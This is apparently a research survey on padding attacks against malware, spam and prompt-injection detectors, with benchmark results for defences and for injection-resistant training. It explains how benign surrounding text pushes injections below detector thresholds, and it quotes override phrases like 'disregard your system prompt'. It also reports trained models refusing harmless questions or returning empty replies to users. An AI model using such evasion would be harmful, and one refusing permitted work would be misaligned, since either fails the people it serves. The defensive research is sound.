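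Rewriting both removes and adds content. For example, an attacker might replace calls to the Windows function CreateFile with calls to CreateFileEx, which lowers one count and raises the other. A detector can counter this by using the sum of the two counts, which the replacement leaves unchanged. Gimenez and colleagues built a system, ERDALT, that learns such combinations from examples of attacks. It resisted the attacks on 96.0% of the files and had an AUC of 93.0%, but its guarantee holds only if the training examples include every kind of change the attacker can make.

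### Detectors without negative weights

The simplest way to make a learned detector monotone is to forbid negative weights. In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, the researchers did this by setting any negative weight to zero after each step of training. Their logistic regression model then flags an input when

$$\sum_i w_i x_i \ge |b|, \qquad w_i \ge 0$$

where $b$ is a negative constant learned in training. Benign examples still influence where training puts this threshold, but benign features no longer count in favour of a new input.

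The same constraint suits MalConv, because content added at the end of a file can't lower the model's filter responses. If no weight after the filters is negative, higher responses can't lower the predicted probability of malware.

The researchers attacked versions with and without the constraint, assuming an attacker who knew the model completely but could only add content:

| Detector | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, non-negative | Evasion, ordinary | Evasion, non-negative |
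|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 94.1% | 89.4% | 95.4% | 0.6% |
| N-gram malware model | 95.5% | 91.1% | 100% | 0% |
| Spam filter, 2006 mail | 96.5% | 82.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Spam filter, 2007 mail | 99.7% | 93.6% | 100% | 0% |

The accuracy figures are for unpadded inputs. Adding just 41 byte sequences was enough to make the ordinary n-gram model fail on every file, and the ordinary spam filters failed after seven added words in 2006 and four in 2007.

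For malware, most of the lost accuracy came from missed malware rather than false positives, a trade-off the researchers considered acceptable for a security product. The spam results are harder to accept. Based on the published figures, the non-negative filter flagged about 15% of legitimate email in 2006 and 7% in 2007, if the test mail had the same mix of spam and legitimate email as the whole collection. The ordinary filter flagged about 0.2% in 2007. A higher threshold would reduce the false positives but miss more spam, and the 2006 filter already missed 18% of it.

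The attack got 0.6% of files past the non-negative MalConv, which in theory should have stopped them all. MalConv fills the unused part of its 2 MB input with a special end-of-file value, and it had learned to count this value as weak evidence of malware, probably because the malware in its training data tended to be smaller than the harmless files. Added content replaced some of the filler and so removed some of that evidence. Random bytes worked just as well, which confirms that the attack's choice of bytes wasn't responsible. The researchers suggested forcing the filler's value to zero in training.

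A more serious mistake is to use the wrong final step. Some networks compute one total for harm, $H$, and another for harmlessness, $B$, and combine them with a function called softmax:

$$P(\text{harmful})=\frac{e^{H}}{e^{H}+e^{B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{B-H}}$$

Even if every weight is non-negative, added content can raise $B$ and so lower the probability of harm. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (Gibert, Le and colleagues, 2024) reports that the non-negative MalConv supplied for a public evasion competition had this fault. Ebrahimi and colleagues got 96% of files past a non-negative network, possibly because they used that copy. The same fault could explain why other studies, cited in *Mal2GCN* (2021), were able to evade non-negative MalConv by appending bytes.

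Gibert and colleagues also couldn't replicate the original non-negative MalConv results, and had no public code or weights to check. This doesn't affect the proof, but it means the accuracy and evasion figures for MalConv need independent confirmation.

The constraint must also cover every part of a network that could reverse the effect of an addition. The detector in *Mal2GCN* uses two networks in sequence to analyse which functions in a program call which others. Constraining only one of the networks left the detector open to benign additions. Kouzemtchenko (2018), in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, tried looser limits to recover the lost accuracy, but a detector that keeps some negative weights generally loses the guarantee.

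### Keeping the benign evidence that attackers can't add

A monotone detector must ignore benign evidence that an attacker can add, but it can use other benign evidence. Incer and colleagues included a feature that equals 1 when a program lacks a given trusted company's digital signature. An attacker can strip a signature, which raises the score, but would have trouble obtaining one.

Incer and colleagues went through 13 categories of features in this way and kept eight. They kept imports and file operations because a program usually needs the ones it has. They dropped the internet addresses a program contacts because an attacker can move to another server. Whether the guarantee holds in practice depends on these judgments, which they didn't test by attacking the detector.

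Incer and colleagues tested the monotone detector realistically, training on 500,000 scans from before a given date and testing on the next 40,000. They repeated this for five dates in 2013 and 2014. On average, the ordinary detector caught 74.6% of the malware with 0.9% false positives, while the monotone one caught 61.9% with 1.0%. They describe the drop of about 13 percentage points as the tradeoff for security. But the monotone detector had only about half as many features, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop came from monotonicity.

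Pairing the monotone detector with the ordinary one, and flagging a program if either did, recovered most of the loss. Two detectors produce more false positives than one, so each needed a stricter threshold. Averaged over the five dates, the pair caught about 75% of the malware with 1% false positives, roughly what the ordinary detector achieved alone. At its stricter threshold, the monotone detector caught about 56%, and padding can't reduce that share. An attacker could still try to pad the other 19%, which only the ordinary detector caught.

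Microsoft adopted monotone models for its Defender antivirus in late 2018 and described them in a 2019 blog post. They caught less malware overall than its ordinary models, so the company ran both. One monotone model was blocking malware that the others missed on an average of 200,000 devices a month.

That is good evidence that monotone models are useful in a large commercial product, but weaker evidence that they resist padding. Microsoft didn't say how much of this malware contained added benign content, and it gave no false-positive rates. It called the models key to preventing attacks like Skylight's, but reported no test with Skylight's strings. Defender also fed the scores of all its models into another learned model. The guarantee still holds after that step only if a high score from a monotone model is enough to block a file, whatever the other scores are.

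Microsoft also disagreed with Incer and colleagues about signatures. It described attackers who impersonated legitimate businesses to get trusted certificates for their malware, and its monotone models did not use certificates.

### Scoring the parts of a message separately

Jorgensen and colleagues looked for a way to use good words as evidence without letting them cancel out the bad ones. Their filter splits an email into parts, scores each part and treats the email as spam if any part is spam. This is a form of multiple-instance learning, in which the training labels apply to whole emails and the filter has to work out which parts are responsible. If $p_j$ is the estimated probability that part $j$ is spam, then

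$$P(\text{spam})=1-\prod_j (1-p_j)$$

They tried four ways of splitting an email:

- **Half:** cut the text in the middle.
- **Term:** sort the words into those typical of spam, those typical of legitimate email and neutral ones.
- **Projection:** build one profile of spam and one of legitimate email from the training data, and measure how far the message's word vector points towards each.
- **Subtraction:** subtract the average spam message from the word vector to get one part, and the average legitimate message to get the other.

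The table shows the share of spam caught in the two tests described earlier, one with 500 good words added to half of the spam and the other with every good word added to all of it.

| Splitting method | No padding | 500 good words | Every good word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | 96.3% | 92.7% | 74.3% |
| Half | 97.2% | 67.3% | 41.6% |
| Projection | 93.8% | 60.7% | 46.6% |
| Subtraction | 97.4% | 56.5% | 34.8% |
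| No splitting (logistic regression) | 98.6% | 56.7% | 5.7% |

These differences make sense if scoring the parts works for the same reason as monotonicity. Suppose a detector gives a message the highest score of any of its parts:

$$S=\max_j s_j$$

If a detector uses the highest score among an input's parts, adding a part can raise the score but never lower it. The formula that Jorgensen and colleagues used has the same property, because each new part multiplies a product by a number no greater than 1, and a smaller product gives a higher score. This holds only if the padding arrives as a separate part and leaves the existing parts unchanged, because benign words within a part can still lower that part's score.

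Cutting a message in half doesn't meet this condition, because there are always two parts and text added at the end moves the midpoint. Jorgensen and colleagues acknowledged that a large enough block of good words can outweigh the bad words in both halves, and believed this had happened in their own test. When they instead mixed good words into the spam, with three before and after every six words of the original, the filter caught only 50.6% of the spam. Splitting by projection or subtraction doesn't depend on word positions, but good words change the word vector of the whole message and therefore both parts.

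Sorting by word type comes closest to meeting the condition, because it keeps good words out of the part that holds the bad ones. However many good words the spammer adds, the overall probability of spam can't fall below that part's probability. When Jorgensen and colleagues kept only the part with the bad words, padding had no effect, but the filter caught at most 75.7% of the spam. The full version did much better on normal email because it used the other words too. Under the strongest attack, its detection rate fell to 74.3%, about the same as with the bad words alone.

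Scoring parts separately also gives a detector more chances to make a false positive. If each part of a harmless input has a probability $q$ of looking harmful, and the parts are independent, the probability that at least one of $n$ parts does is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

At $q=1\%$, the total rate is 3% for three parts, 18% for 20 and 63% for 100. Keeping the total at 1% with 100 parts would require a rate of about 0.01% per part. Parts of the same email or file aren't independent, so the increase would usually be smaller. The increase matters little for an email in two or three parts, but it could be severe for a program split into thousands of blocks or for a prompt-injection detector that scores a long document in segments.

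### Certificates for a limited number of bytes

Other researchers settle for a robustness certificate, which guarantees that a detector's verdict on a particular file will stay the same if the attacker changes no more than a given small number of bytes.

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, obtain such certificates by deleting most of the file. They make many copies, delete each byte of each copy at random with a probability such as 99.5%, and let a version of MalConv trained on such remnants vote on them. Suppose it flags a share $\mu$ of the copies of a malware file, and the attacker then adds $k$ bytes. A copy loses all the added bytes with probability $0.995^k$, and what remains is then no different from a copy of the original file. The share flagged after the attack is therefore at least

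$$0.995^k\,\mu$$

The file remains flagged as long as this stays above one half. That holds for up to 138 added bytes when $\mu=1$ and up to 117 when $\mu=0.9$. The actual certificates are probabilistic because Huang and colleagues estimate $\mu$ from a sample of copies. Their general version also covers deletions and replacements, which makes it slightly stricter.

Deleting more bytes gives a larger guarantee but leaves the detector less to work with. On one of their two collections, they found:

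| Bytes deleted | Accuracy | Median certified change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | None |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes |

At a 99.5% deletion rate, the detector classified 91% of files correctly and was certified against changes of 128 bytes to them. Lowering the share of votes needed to flag a file raised the median certified change for malware to as much as 582 bytes without reducing accuracy. Accuracy fell more on the other collection, from 98.9% to 86.9% at a 99% deletion rate.

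These guarantees cover changes far smaller than those made in the attacks. Kolosnjaji and Suciu's teams added 10,000 bytes to each file, and Skylight's list of strings took up about 60 KB. Attacks that exceed the certified size can still fail. Huang and colleagues found that their detector resisted four of six published attacks better than an ordinary one, even though most of those attacks made changes far beyond that size, but these experiments don't guarantee resistance to other attacks. *AdaptDel* (2025) adjusts the deletion rate to each input, for instance to its length, and reports better tradeoffs between accuracy and certified size. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) instead applies random changes to a file's features, to try to certify detectors against malware that rewrites its own code.

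Gibert and colleagues criticised the 128-byte guarantee as too small and proposed one that grows with the file. Their detector splits a program into chunks of equal size, classifies each chunk separately and takes a majority vote, with ties counting as malicious. It first extends the file's headers and sections to a whole number of chunks, so that inserted content doesn't shift the rest, as it did when Jorgensen and colleagues cut emails in half. If $n_m$ chunks look malicious and $n_b$ look benign, content that fills $\Delta$ new chunks can't change a malicious verdict as long as

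$$n_m \ge n_b+\Delta$$

Adding 40 chunks to a file with 70 malicious-looking chunks and 30 benign ones cannot change the detector's malicious verdict. At 500 bytes per chunk, that would be 20,000 added bytes. The result has no sampling error because the detector examines every chunk.

The attacker can still evade detection by adding 41 chunks that look benign. A rule that flagged the file if any chunk looked malicious would resist any number of added chunks, but a single misjudged chunk would then flag a harmless program. A majority vote avoids that problem but misses small payloads in large programs. If a backdoor occupies 5 chunks of a program and the other 95 look benign, the detector passes the program without any padding, and there is no malicious verdict for the certificate to protect.

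## Tests of prompt-injection detectors on harmless text and surrounding context

Most prompt-injection detectors don't give each word a fixed weight, so researchers have to use test inputs to find out what changes the score. One test uses harmless text that contains words typical of attacks. If the detector flags the text, it probably treats those words as evidence of an attack. Another test keeps one injection fixed and changes the text around it. If the score falls when the surrounding text is harmless, the detector treats that text as evidence against an attack.

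The only direct test for padding is to change the text around an attack. A list of forbidden phrases would flag every harmless question that quoted one, but adding text could not get a flagged attack past it, because it is a monotone detector. A detector can therefore wrongly flag many harmless texts that contain attack-like words and still be immune to padding.

### Harmless prompts that contain attack words

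NotInject is a set of 339 harmless prompts seeded with words common in injections. According to *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), NotInject's creators attributed over-defense to shortcuts based on individual words. The creators also warned that the set may understate the problem, since real prompts are more varied than prompts written around planted words.

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested ProtectAI's released detector and both released versions of Prompt Guard 2 (86M and 22M) on NotInject. Biswas set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in an ordinary collection. At those thresholds, ProtectAI's detector flagged 46% of NotInject, the 86M version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged 19%, and the 22M version flagged 13%.

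The thresholds were very low (between 0.004 and 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1), so the detectors would flag fewer prompts at the usual setting of 0.5. But each detector used the same threshold for both collections, so something about NotInject's prompts must have raised their scores, probably the attack words. Scoring the same prompts with those words replaced would test this.

An ordinary test set can miss this kind of error altogether. *Beyond Pattern Matching* describes a detector, added to an open-source tool, that uses a method from bioinformatics to compare text with known attacks. The addition caused no new false positives on the 56 harmless prompts in one public test set, but it raised the tool's false positives on NotInject from 3 to 13.

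Shire and Kim built a larger set of 1,472 harmless prompts. They wrote 600 to resemble attacks, in categories such as security education and guardrail design. The other 872 came from three public collections of questions and conversations, and covered subjects such as security, system prompts and model behaviour. A second annotator labelled a sample of 200 prompts without seeing the first annotator's labels, and the two agreed on whether the prompt was harmless in 199 cases.

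They then trained three detectors on the same 27,093 examples. One was a linear model that adds up weights for words and word pairs, much like the maximum entropy spam filter. The others, DistilBERT and the larger DeBERTa, are neural networks that read words in context. The table shows the share of harmless prompts that each one flagged:

| Detector | Ordinary prompts | Public prompts on security-related subjects | Prompts written to resemble attacks |
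|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 5.1% | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| DistilBERT | 2.5% | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| DeBERTa | 1.2% | 31.4% | 48.1% |

DeBERTa looks excellent on ordinary prompts but blocks nearly a third of real users' questions about security and related subjects. Shire and Kim looked for thresholds that kept F1, a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms, at 0.95 or above, but even the best of these left each detector flagging between 23% and 28% of the public prompts on average. Shire and Kim deliberately chose difficult prompts, so these rates don't predict how often a detector would block ordinary traffic.

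### Which words raised the score

The cause is visible in the linear model's word weights. Words with large weights towards "injection" included "tool" (5.88), "internal" (5.83), "disregard" (5.18), "system" (5.11) and "instructions" (4.53). A question about why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky in a legal research tool contains three of these words, and the model gives it a 0.717 probability of being an attack. The model gives 0.850 to a request for help writing a system prompt that resists role-hijacking, although that user is trying to prevent attacks.

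The largest weights belonged to common words such as "and", "the" and "you". These words can't indicate an attack by themselves, so their weights presumably reflect how the attacks in the training data happened to be written.

Shire and Kim could show this mechanism only for the linear model, because it is the only one in which each word has a fixed weight. In DistilBERT or DeBERTa, the effect of "disregard" depends on the rest of the prompt, so no single number in the network represents it. Researchers could estimate the effect by replacing the word and scoring the prompt again, or by analysing the network's internal calculations. Shire and Kim did neither, and they hypothesise that the neural detectors rely on similar associations.

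The errors are consistent with that hypothesis. In one training run, DeBERTa gave 32% of the harmless test prompts an attack probability of at least 0.9, so these errors weren't borderline. But vocabulary may be only part of the explanation. DeBERTa flagged 59% of the public prompts that contained instruction-like phrases such as "act as a", compared with 25% of those that didn't. Such phrasing is also a surface feature, since people often use it in harmless requests.

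Retraining had the same limitation as it did for spam filters. Shire and Kim added 419 harmless prompts with security-related language to the training data, in a style similar to their own test prompts. DeBERTa's false positive rate on those test prompts fell from 48.1% to 0.1%, but on the public prompts the rate barely changed, from 31.4% to 31.0%. Adding between 100 and 419 such prompts made no consistent difference to the rate on public prompts. Shire and Kim didn't try adding prompts from the public collections, which might have worked better.

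### Attacks placed inside harmless documents

Shire and Kim also padded 333 of their harmless prompts with other text to imitate a passage retrieved from a document. DeBERTa flagged 80% of the padded prompts, compared with 38% of the full set without padding. The added text seems to have made harmless prompts look more like attacks, but this test doesn't show how padding would affect the detection of real attacks.

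Biswas tested real attacks. The thresholds from the ordinary collection stayed fixed while the type of attack changed, as they would for a company that tunes a detector once and then deploys it. The miss rates ranged from 1% to 97%:

| Type of attack | ProtectAI | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Prompt Guard 2 (22M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks, which try to make a model drop its safety rules | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
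| Injections in standalone prompts | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% |
| Scams or misinformation inserted in a document | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
| Instructions in a document to change the form of the output | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% |

The instructions in the last row told a model, for example, to reply in emoji or another language. They override the user's task but don't sound harmful. Biswas ran the document attacks on two small language models, and about two in five succeeded. Attacks the detectors had missed succeeded about as often as those they had caught, so the misses can't be dismissed as failed attacks.

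The detectors also gave the missed attacks scores very close to zero, which Biswas describes as missing them with near-certainty. This is partly because the thresholds were low. With a threshold of 0.004, any missed attack must score below 0.004, which amounts to more than 99.6% confidence that it is harmless. Biswas acknowledges this, and found that the average score of missed attacks was 2 to 30 times lower than the threshold, depending on the test. Sending uncertain cases to a human reviewer would therefore catch few of these attacks.

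To find out what was causing the misses, Biswas compared instructions that had harmful wording with instructions that had harmless wording. Each was scored alone and inside harmless documents. The table gives the average attack probability:

| Detector | Harmless wording, alone | Harmless wording, in a document | Harmful wording, alone | Harmful wording, in a document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | 0.523 | 0.070 | 0.226 | 0.086 |
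| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.012 |

An instruction becomes an indirect injection when it is placed in a document, so a good detector should score it higher there. ProtectAI's score instead fell to about a seventh of its original value when the wording was harmless.

Biswas concludes that Prompt Guard 2 responds to harmful wording and hardly at all to where the instruction appears. That describes the larger version well. The smaller version scored both kinds of wording almost the same when the instructions stood alone, and its scores fell when the instructions appeared in documents. Its behavior therefore looks more like a weaker form of ProtectAI's pattern.

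### The matched-length control

A document also makes the input longer, and length alone might lower the score. Biswas tested this by surrounding the same harmlessly worded instructions with either a coherent harmless document or neutral padding of equal length, from zero to 600 characters.

The average score from ProtectAI's detector started at the same point in both cases. It fell to 0.007 with 600 characters of coherent text, well below the detector's threshold of 0.028, and rose to 0.600 with 600 characters of neutral padding. Length can't explain the difference, because both inputs were equally long.

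This is the closest parallel to adding good words to spam. The payload stays the same, and about a paragraph of ordinary text moves the average score across the threshold. It is less clear which property of the text causes the shift. Biswas attributes it to coherence, but the document also contained different words from the padding. Shuffling the document's words would have removed the coherence while keeping the vocabulary, and so shown whether benign words alone shift this detector's score or the text must also be coherent.

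Biswas reports this control for only one other detector, Prompt Guard 2, whose scores stayed near zero whatever the surrounding context. The instructions already scored close to zero on their own, so padding could hardly lower their scores, and the result isn't evidence that the detector resists it. Harmfully worded instructions would have been a better test, since the detector's larger version gave them an average score of 0.105 when they stood alone.

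Harmless documents don't always lower ProtectAI's score. In the main results, the detector flagged 40% of harmless documents at the fixed threshold, but only 31% of the documents that contained instructions to change the output. The effect must vary between documents, but the averages don't show by how much.

### Whether the detectors saw the injections

Biswas put each injection at the end of its document, and the detectors process only the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of any input. If a document filled those 512 tokens, the detector never received the injection, and the miss would not be evidence about the effect of benign context.

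Biswas rules this out, saying that the longest document with an injection had 206 tokens. But the supporting figures may describe a different set of inputs, perhaps the instructions alone. They cover 250 inputs, whereas the study lists 210 attacks in documents, and their median length of 19 tokens is very short for an email with an instruction added to it.

Other results make truncation an unlikely explanation for most of the misses. The matched-length control added at most 600 characters, or roughly 150 tokens, so the instructions should easily have fit. In the main test, the larger Prompt Guard detector caught 78% of the scams and misinformation in documents while flagging 15% of harmless documents. It could hardly have done so if most of the injections had been cut off. Truncation could still account for some of the other misses.

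*Confidently Wrong* is a single-author preprint, and all its document tests use one benchmark. Biswas planned the comparison of miss rates in advance but not the experiments on wording and surroundings, and says other researchers should repeat those experiments before treating the explanation as established. The matched-length result is strong evidence about ProtectAI's detector in the tested conditions, but weak evidence about prompt-injection detectors in general.

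The three detectors are also small by current standards. Biswas tested a larger model, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, by asking it whether each input contained an injection. At its fixed threshold, it missed 80.5% of the instructions to change the output. But it scored an attacked document higher than a harmless one about 91% of the time, so a threshold chosen for documents would have helped. ProtectAI's detector scored the attacked document higher only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing, and it missed 99% of these attacks when its threshold was reset to flag 1% of harmless documents. Biswas didn't repeat the matched-length control with the larger model.

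Unlike text typical of harmless documents, a statement that the content is safe can make an attack easier to detect. When Biswas added such a statement to each attack, the miss rate fell from 68% to 19% for ProtectAI's detector and from 56% to 4% for the larger Prompt Guard detector, probably because the statement itself resembled an injection. The language model's miss rate, however, rose from 71% to 81%. Biswas also found that automatically rewriting injections as ordinary prose made them harder to detect but stopped many of them from working.

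### Reading the language model's internal signals

A detector can also examine the language model's activations, the lists of numbers that represent the text inside the model. These might reveal that the model is about to follow an injected instruction even if the instruction looks harmless.

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared five methods of this kind on two open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. For each model they used 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs in the same format, and they recorded which attacks the model actually obeyed. The table gives the AUC for each method, where 0.5 is no better than guessing:

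| Method and what it measures | Qwen: obeyed / not obeyed | Gemma: obeyed / not obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| PIShield: activations typical of prompts with injections | 0.637 / 0.898 | 0.821 / 0.980 |
| J-Lens: concepts related to attacks | 0.753 / 0.850 | 0.519 / 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker: attention moving from the task to the outside text | 0.949 / 0.691 | 0.887 / 0.636 |
| Role Confusion: outside text represented like a system message | 0.822 / 0.631 | 0.802 / 0.757 |
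| Exposure probe: signs that the model has met an injection | 0.873 / 0.812 | 0.855 / 0.615 |

PIShield was trained on prompts with and without injections, and it was better at detecting attacks that the model ignored than attacks that succeeded. Gupta and Tembey suggest that explicit attacks are easy for the model both to recognise and to reject. If so, a detector can look accurate while missing many of the subtler attacks that succeed.

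Attention Tracker measures something closer to the attack's effect. Attention is a set of weights that determines how much each part of the input contributes to the next step of processing. If $A_{\text{task}}$ is the attention on the user's task and $A_{\text{outside}}$ is the attention on the outside text, each selected part of the network contributes

$$1-\frac{A_{\text{task}}}{A_{\text{task}}+A_{\text{outside}}}$$

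and the detector averages these values. A harmless document could also raise this score if its length or content attracted attention. On the long papers, résumés, emails and code reviews in *LongPIBench*, Attention Tracker flagged between 23% and 43% of harmless inputs, depending on the task. PIShield flagged none but missed between 13% and 85% of the attacks. Neither result isolates the effect of the surrounding text, but both show that reading internal signals doesn't make long documents easy.

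These methods can learn shortcuts too. Gupta and Tembey cite a study by Fomin in which detectors that read activations had partly learned to recognise which dataset an example came from, and did much worse on a dataset left out of training. They also cite Li, Fan and Zhuang, who found that input length, injection position or visual surface features could explain a detector's high score.

Gupta and Tembey didn't test the same injection with different harmless text around it, so their study can't show whether padding would lower these scores. They also adapted the methods to a single input format, which may have changed how well each worked. Internal signals may help identify attacks that influence the model, but there is no evidence here that these signals avoid the problem Biswas found.

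### Scoring a document in segments

Ordinary detectors also performed poorly on *LongPIBench*'s long documents. ProtectAI's detector missed every attack in the synthetic documents and flagged no harmless ones. Prompt Guard 2 missed at most 5% of the attacks but flagged between 41% and 95% of the harmless documents. *LongPIBench* also tested splitting each document into segments and flagging the whole document if the detector flagged any segment. Benign text in other segments then can't lower the score of the segment that holds the injection, as with the spam filter that scored the parts of an email separately.

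*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tested prompt-injection detection at seven text lengths, using 500 harmless and 500 attacked excerpts from Hillary Clinton's emails at each length. Each attacked excerpt had the injection in the middle. The paper's detector, DeFuse, scores short overlapping windows of text and gives the document the highest score of any window.

DeFuse still ranked attacks above harmless text almost perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000 at 20 words and 0.998 at 2,000 words. But at a fixed threshold of 0.5, it flagged every harmless 2,000-word excerpt. If DeFuse's window settings of 15 and 5 are in words, an excerpt of that length has about 400 windows. If errors were independent across windows, a false-positive rate of 1% per window would flag about 98% of these harmless excerpts.

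A higher threshold for longer documents would solve much of this. With the best threshold for each length, DeFuse caught at least 95% of the attacks without flagging any of the 500 harmless excerpts. This figure is optimistic because the thresholds were chosen from the test results and all the text came from one collection of emails.

Larger windows produce fewer false positives but leave room for benign text beside the injection. The detector in *BrowseSafe++* (2026) takes the highest score from overlapping windows of 512 tokens. The 600 characters that suppressed ProtectAI's score would fit inside one such window, so taking the highest score wouldn't by itself prevent that effect. The training method might help, because it used pairs of passages from the same web page, one with an injection and one without, so the surrounding text did little to predict the label.

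Splitting text can also separate an injected instruction from the injected data that goes with it. *PromptLocate* (2025), which is designed to find the exact injected passage, reports that its segment detector often missed segments that held mostly injected data, because they contained no instruction to detect. It therefore checks the text after each detected instruction for passages that don't fit the context.

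A detector can also compare the parts of a document with one another. One of the detectors in *Beyond Pattern Matching* looks for a sudden change in writing style, which might show where an attacker has inserted text. It achieved a perfect F1 score on documents its developer generated from templates, but it caught none of the 30 injections in a set of 50 new business documents.

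## Tests of language models trained to resist prompt injection

Researchers can change a text and measure how a prompt-injection detector's score for it changes. A language model trained to resist injection gives no such score, so they have to infer what it has learned from which instructions it follows.

### What the training rewards

The training methods StruQ and SecAlign both start by separating instructions from data. *StruQ* (2024) proposed using an ordinary program to put the trusted prompt and the untrusted data into separate fields before the model reads them. The program also removes any field markers from the data so an attacker can't forge a new prompt. StruQ then trains the model to answer only the prompt, using both clean examples and examples with an instruction planted in the data.

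*SecAlign* (2024) uses the same separation but trains on pairs of answers. In one example, the prompt asks for a Python function and the data reads "Determine whether a number is prime. Do dinosaurs exist?" The good answer is the function, and the bad answer is about dinosaurs. Let $p_{\text{old}}(y)$ be the probability that the original model gives to an answer $y$, and $p_{\text{new}}(y)$ the probability that the model being trained gives it. The logarithm of their ratio is positive if training has made the answer more likely:

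$$r(y)=\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y)}{p_{\text{old}}(y)}$$

Training then minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y_{\text{good}})-r(y_{\text{bad}})\,]\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is a squashing function and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls when the good answer becomes more likely than it was originally and the bad answer becomes less likely.

This formula doesn't include the authority of a source. Any rule that picks the good answer in the training examples earns the same reward. SecAlign's planted questions always came at the end of the data, so the rule "ignore the last instruction" would have worked as well in training as "ignore instructions in the data field".

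Both methods are meant to teach the model to answer the user and ignore the planted question, and neither rewards refusal.

Wallace and colleagues' instruction-hierarchy training ranks the sources of instructions. It can also teach a shortcut if every hostile instruction in the training data comes from a low-ranked source, because recognising hostile wording then works as well on that data as checking the source.

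Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, tested for this with a GPT-3.5 model they had trained on hierarchy data of this kind. Each system message told the model to refuse certain requests, such as those for specific investment advice, and the user then made such a request. The researchers added a sentence, which told the model to ignore its constraints, to either the user's message or the system message.

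The original model refused 100% of the time when the sentence lifting the rule came from the user, but only 74% when it came from the system message, which has the authority to lift its own rules. After training, the figures were 99.8% and 99.2%. Training had nearly removed a difference in behaviour that it was supposed to strengthen, although one could defend the trained model's refusals, since a system message that sets a rule and then cancels it is contradictory.

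### Learning to ignore the last instruction

The position shortcut caused a more visible failure. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied SecAlign-style training to Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and tested it on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which a model uses tools such as email and files. In one task, the system message gave general instructions, and the user then asked the model to read a file of landlord's notices and adjust a rent payment. The model returned an empty reply because it had learned to ignore the last instruction in the input, which in this case was the user's request.

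The remedy was to put about half of the planted instructions at the beginning of the data. The table compares the model before training with two versions that differ only in where the planted instructions sat:

| Measure | Before training | Planted at the end only | Planted at either end |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed | 59.8% | 15.5% | 84.5% |
| AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
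| Web-navigation tasks completed | 62.2% | 48.6% | 59.5% |
| Graduate-level science questions answered correctly | 50.0% | 38.9% | 48.0% |

Moving the planted text was enough to restore the model's usefulness, which is strong evidence that the model had learned to rely on the text's position instead of its authority. The 0% attack rate in the middle column overstates the model's resistance, because a model that returns empty replies can't carry out anyone's instructions, including an attacker's.

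Besides the position of the planted instructions, SecAlign had a problem with its example answers, which came from an older dataset. Both trained versions in the table instead learned from answers that the original model had written. When Chen and colleagues moved the planted instructions but used answers from an old OpenAI model, the completion rate on AgentDojo was again 15.5%. A loss of ability after this kind of training can therefore come from poor example answers as well as from a shortcut.

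The same confusion can continue through a conversation. In an example from *Heads of Security* (2026), the user asks a SecAlign model for a video title and later asks about the differences between Python and JavaScript. The model suggests titles for a video about Python and JavaScript, treating the trusted user's new request as more data for the old one.

### Two harmless questions in one prompt

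*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed search for shortcuts in these models. The researchers compared the open models Llama 3 and Mistral before and after StruQ and SecAlign training. They suspected that the trained models would be more likely to reject harmless text if it came later in the prompt, contained words common in attacks, or covered a topic missing from the training data.

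To test position, they put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt and checked the answer to each. The questions came from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, GPQA, which covers graduate-level science, and AIME, a mathematics competition. The table shows how often the models failed to answer, which Li and colleagues call the refusal rate:

| Model | MMLU, first question | MMLU, second question | GPQA, first question | GPQA, second question |
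|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 before training | 0.5% | 4.0% | 0% | 8.0% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% | 14.0% | 66.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% | 4.0% | 50.0% |
| Mistral before training | 2.7% | 2.3% | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% | 14.0% | 34.0% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% | 6.0% | 74.0% |

The AIME results show the same pattern. After training, the models refused the second question 13% to 40% of the time, but there were only 30 problems and no model solved any of them.

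Li and colleagues counted as a "refusal" any reply from which they couldn't extract an answer, including an empty one. Mistral's rate was already 24% on the first GPQA questions before any training, so the count includes ordinary failures, but these can't explain the rise to 90%. Llama 3 with StruQ got 5% of the second MMLU questions right, while guessing would have given about 25%, so it was mostly not answering at all.

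### Where the second question sat

For Llama 3, Li and colleagues put the first question in the user's message and the second in the data field. StruQ and SecAlign train a model to ignore questions in the data field, so the second question looked just like the one about dinosaurs.

The trained model was still wrong to skip the second question, because the system message told it to answer both. But the 90% figure doesn't show whether the model skipped that question because it came second or because it was in the data field. Putting both questions in the user's message would have distinguished between the two explanations.

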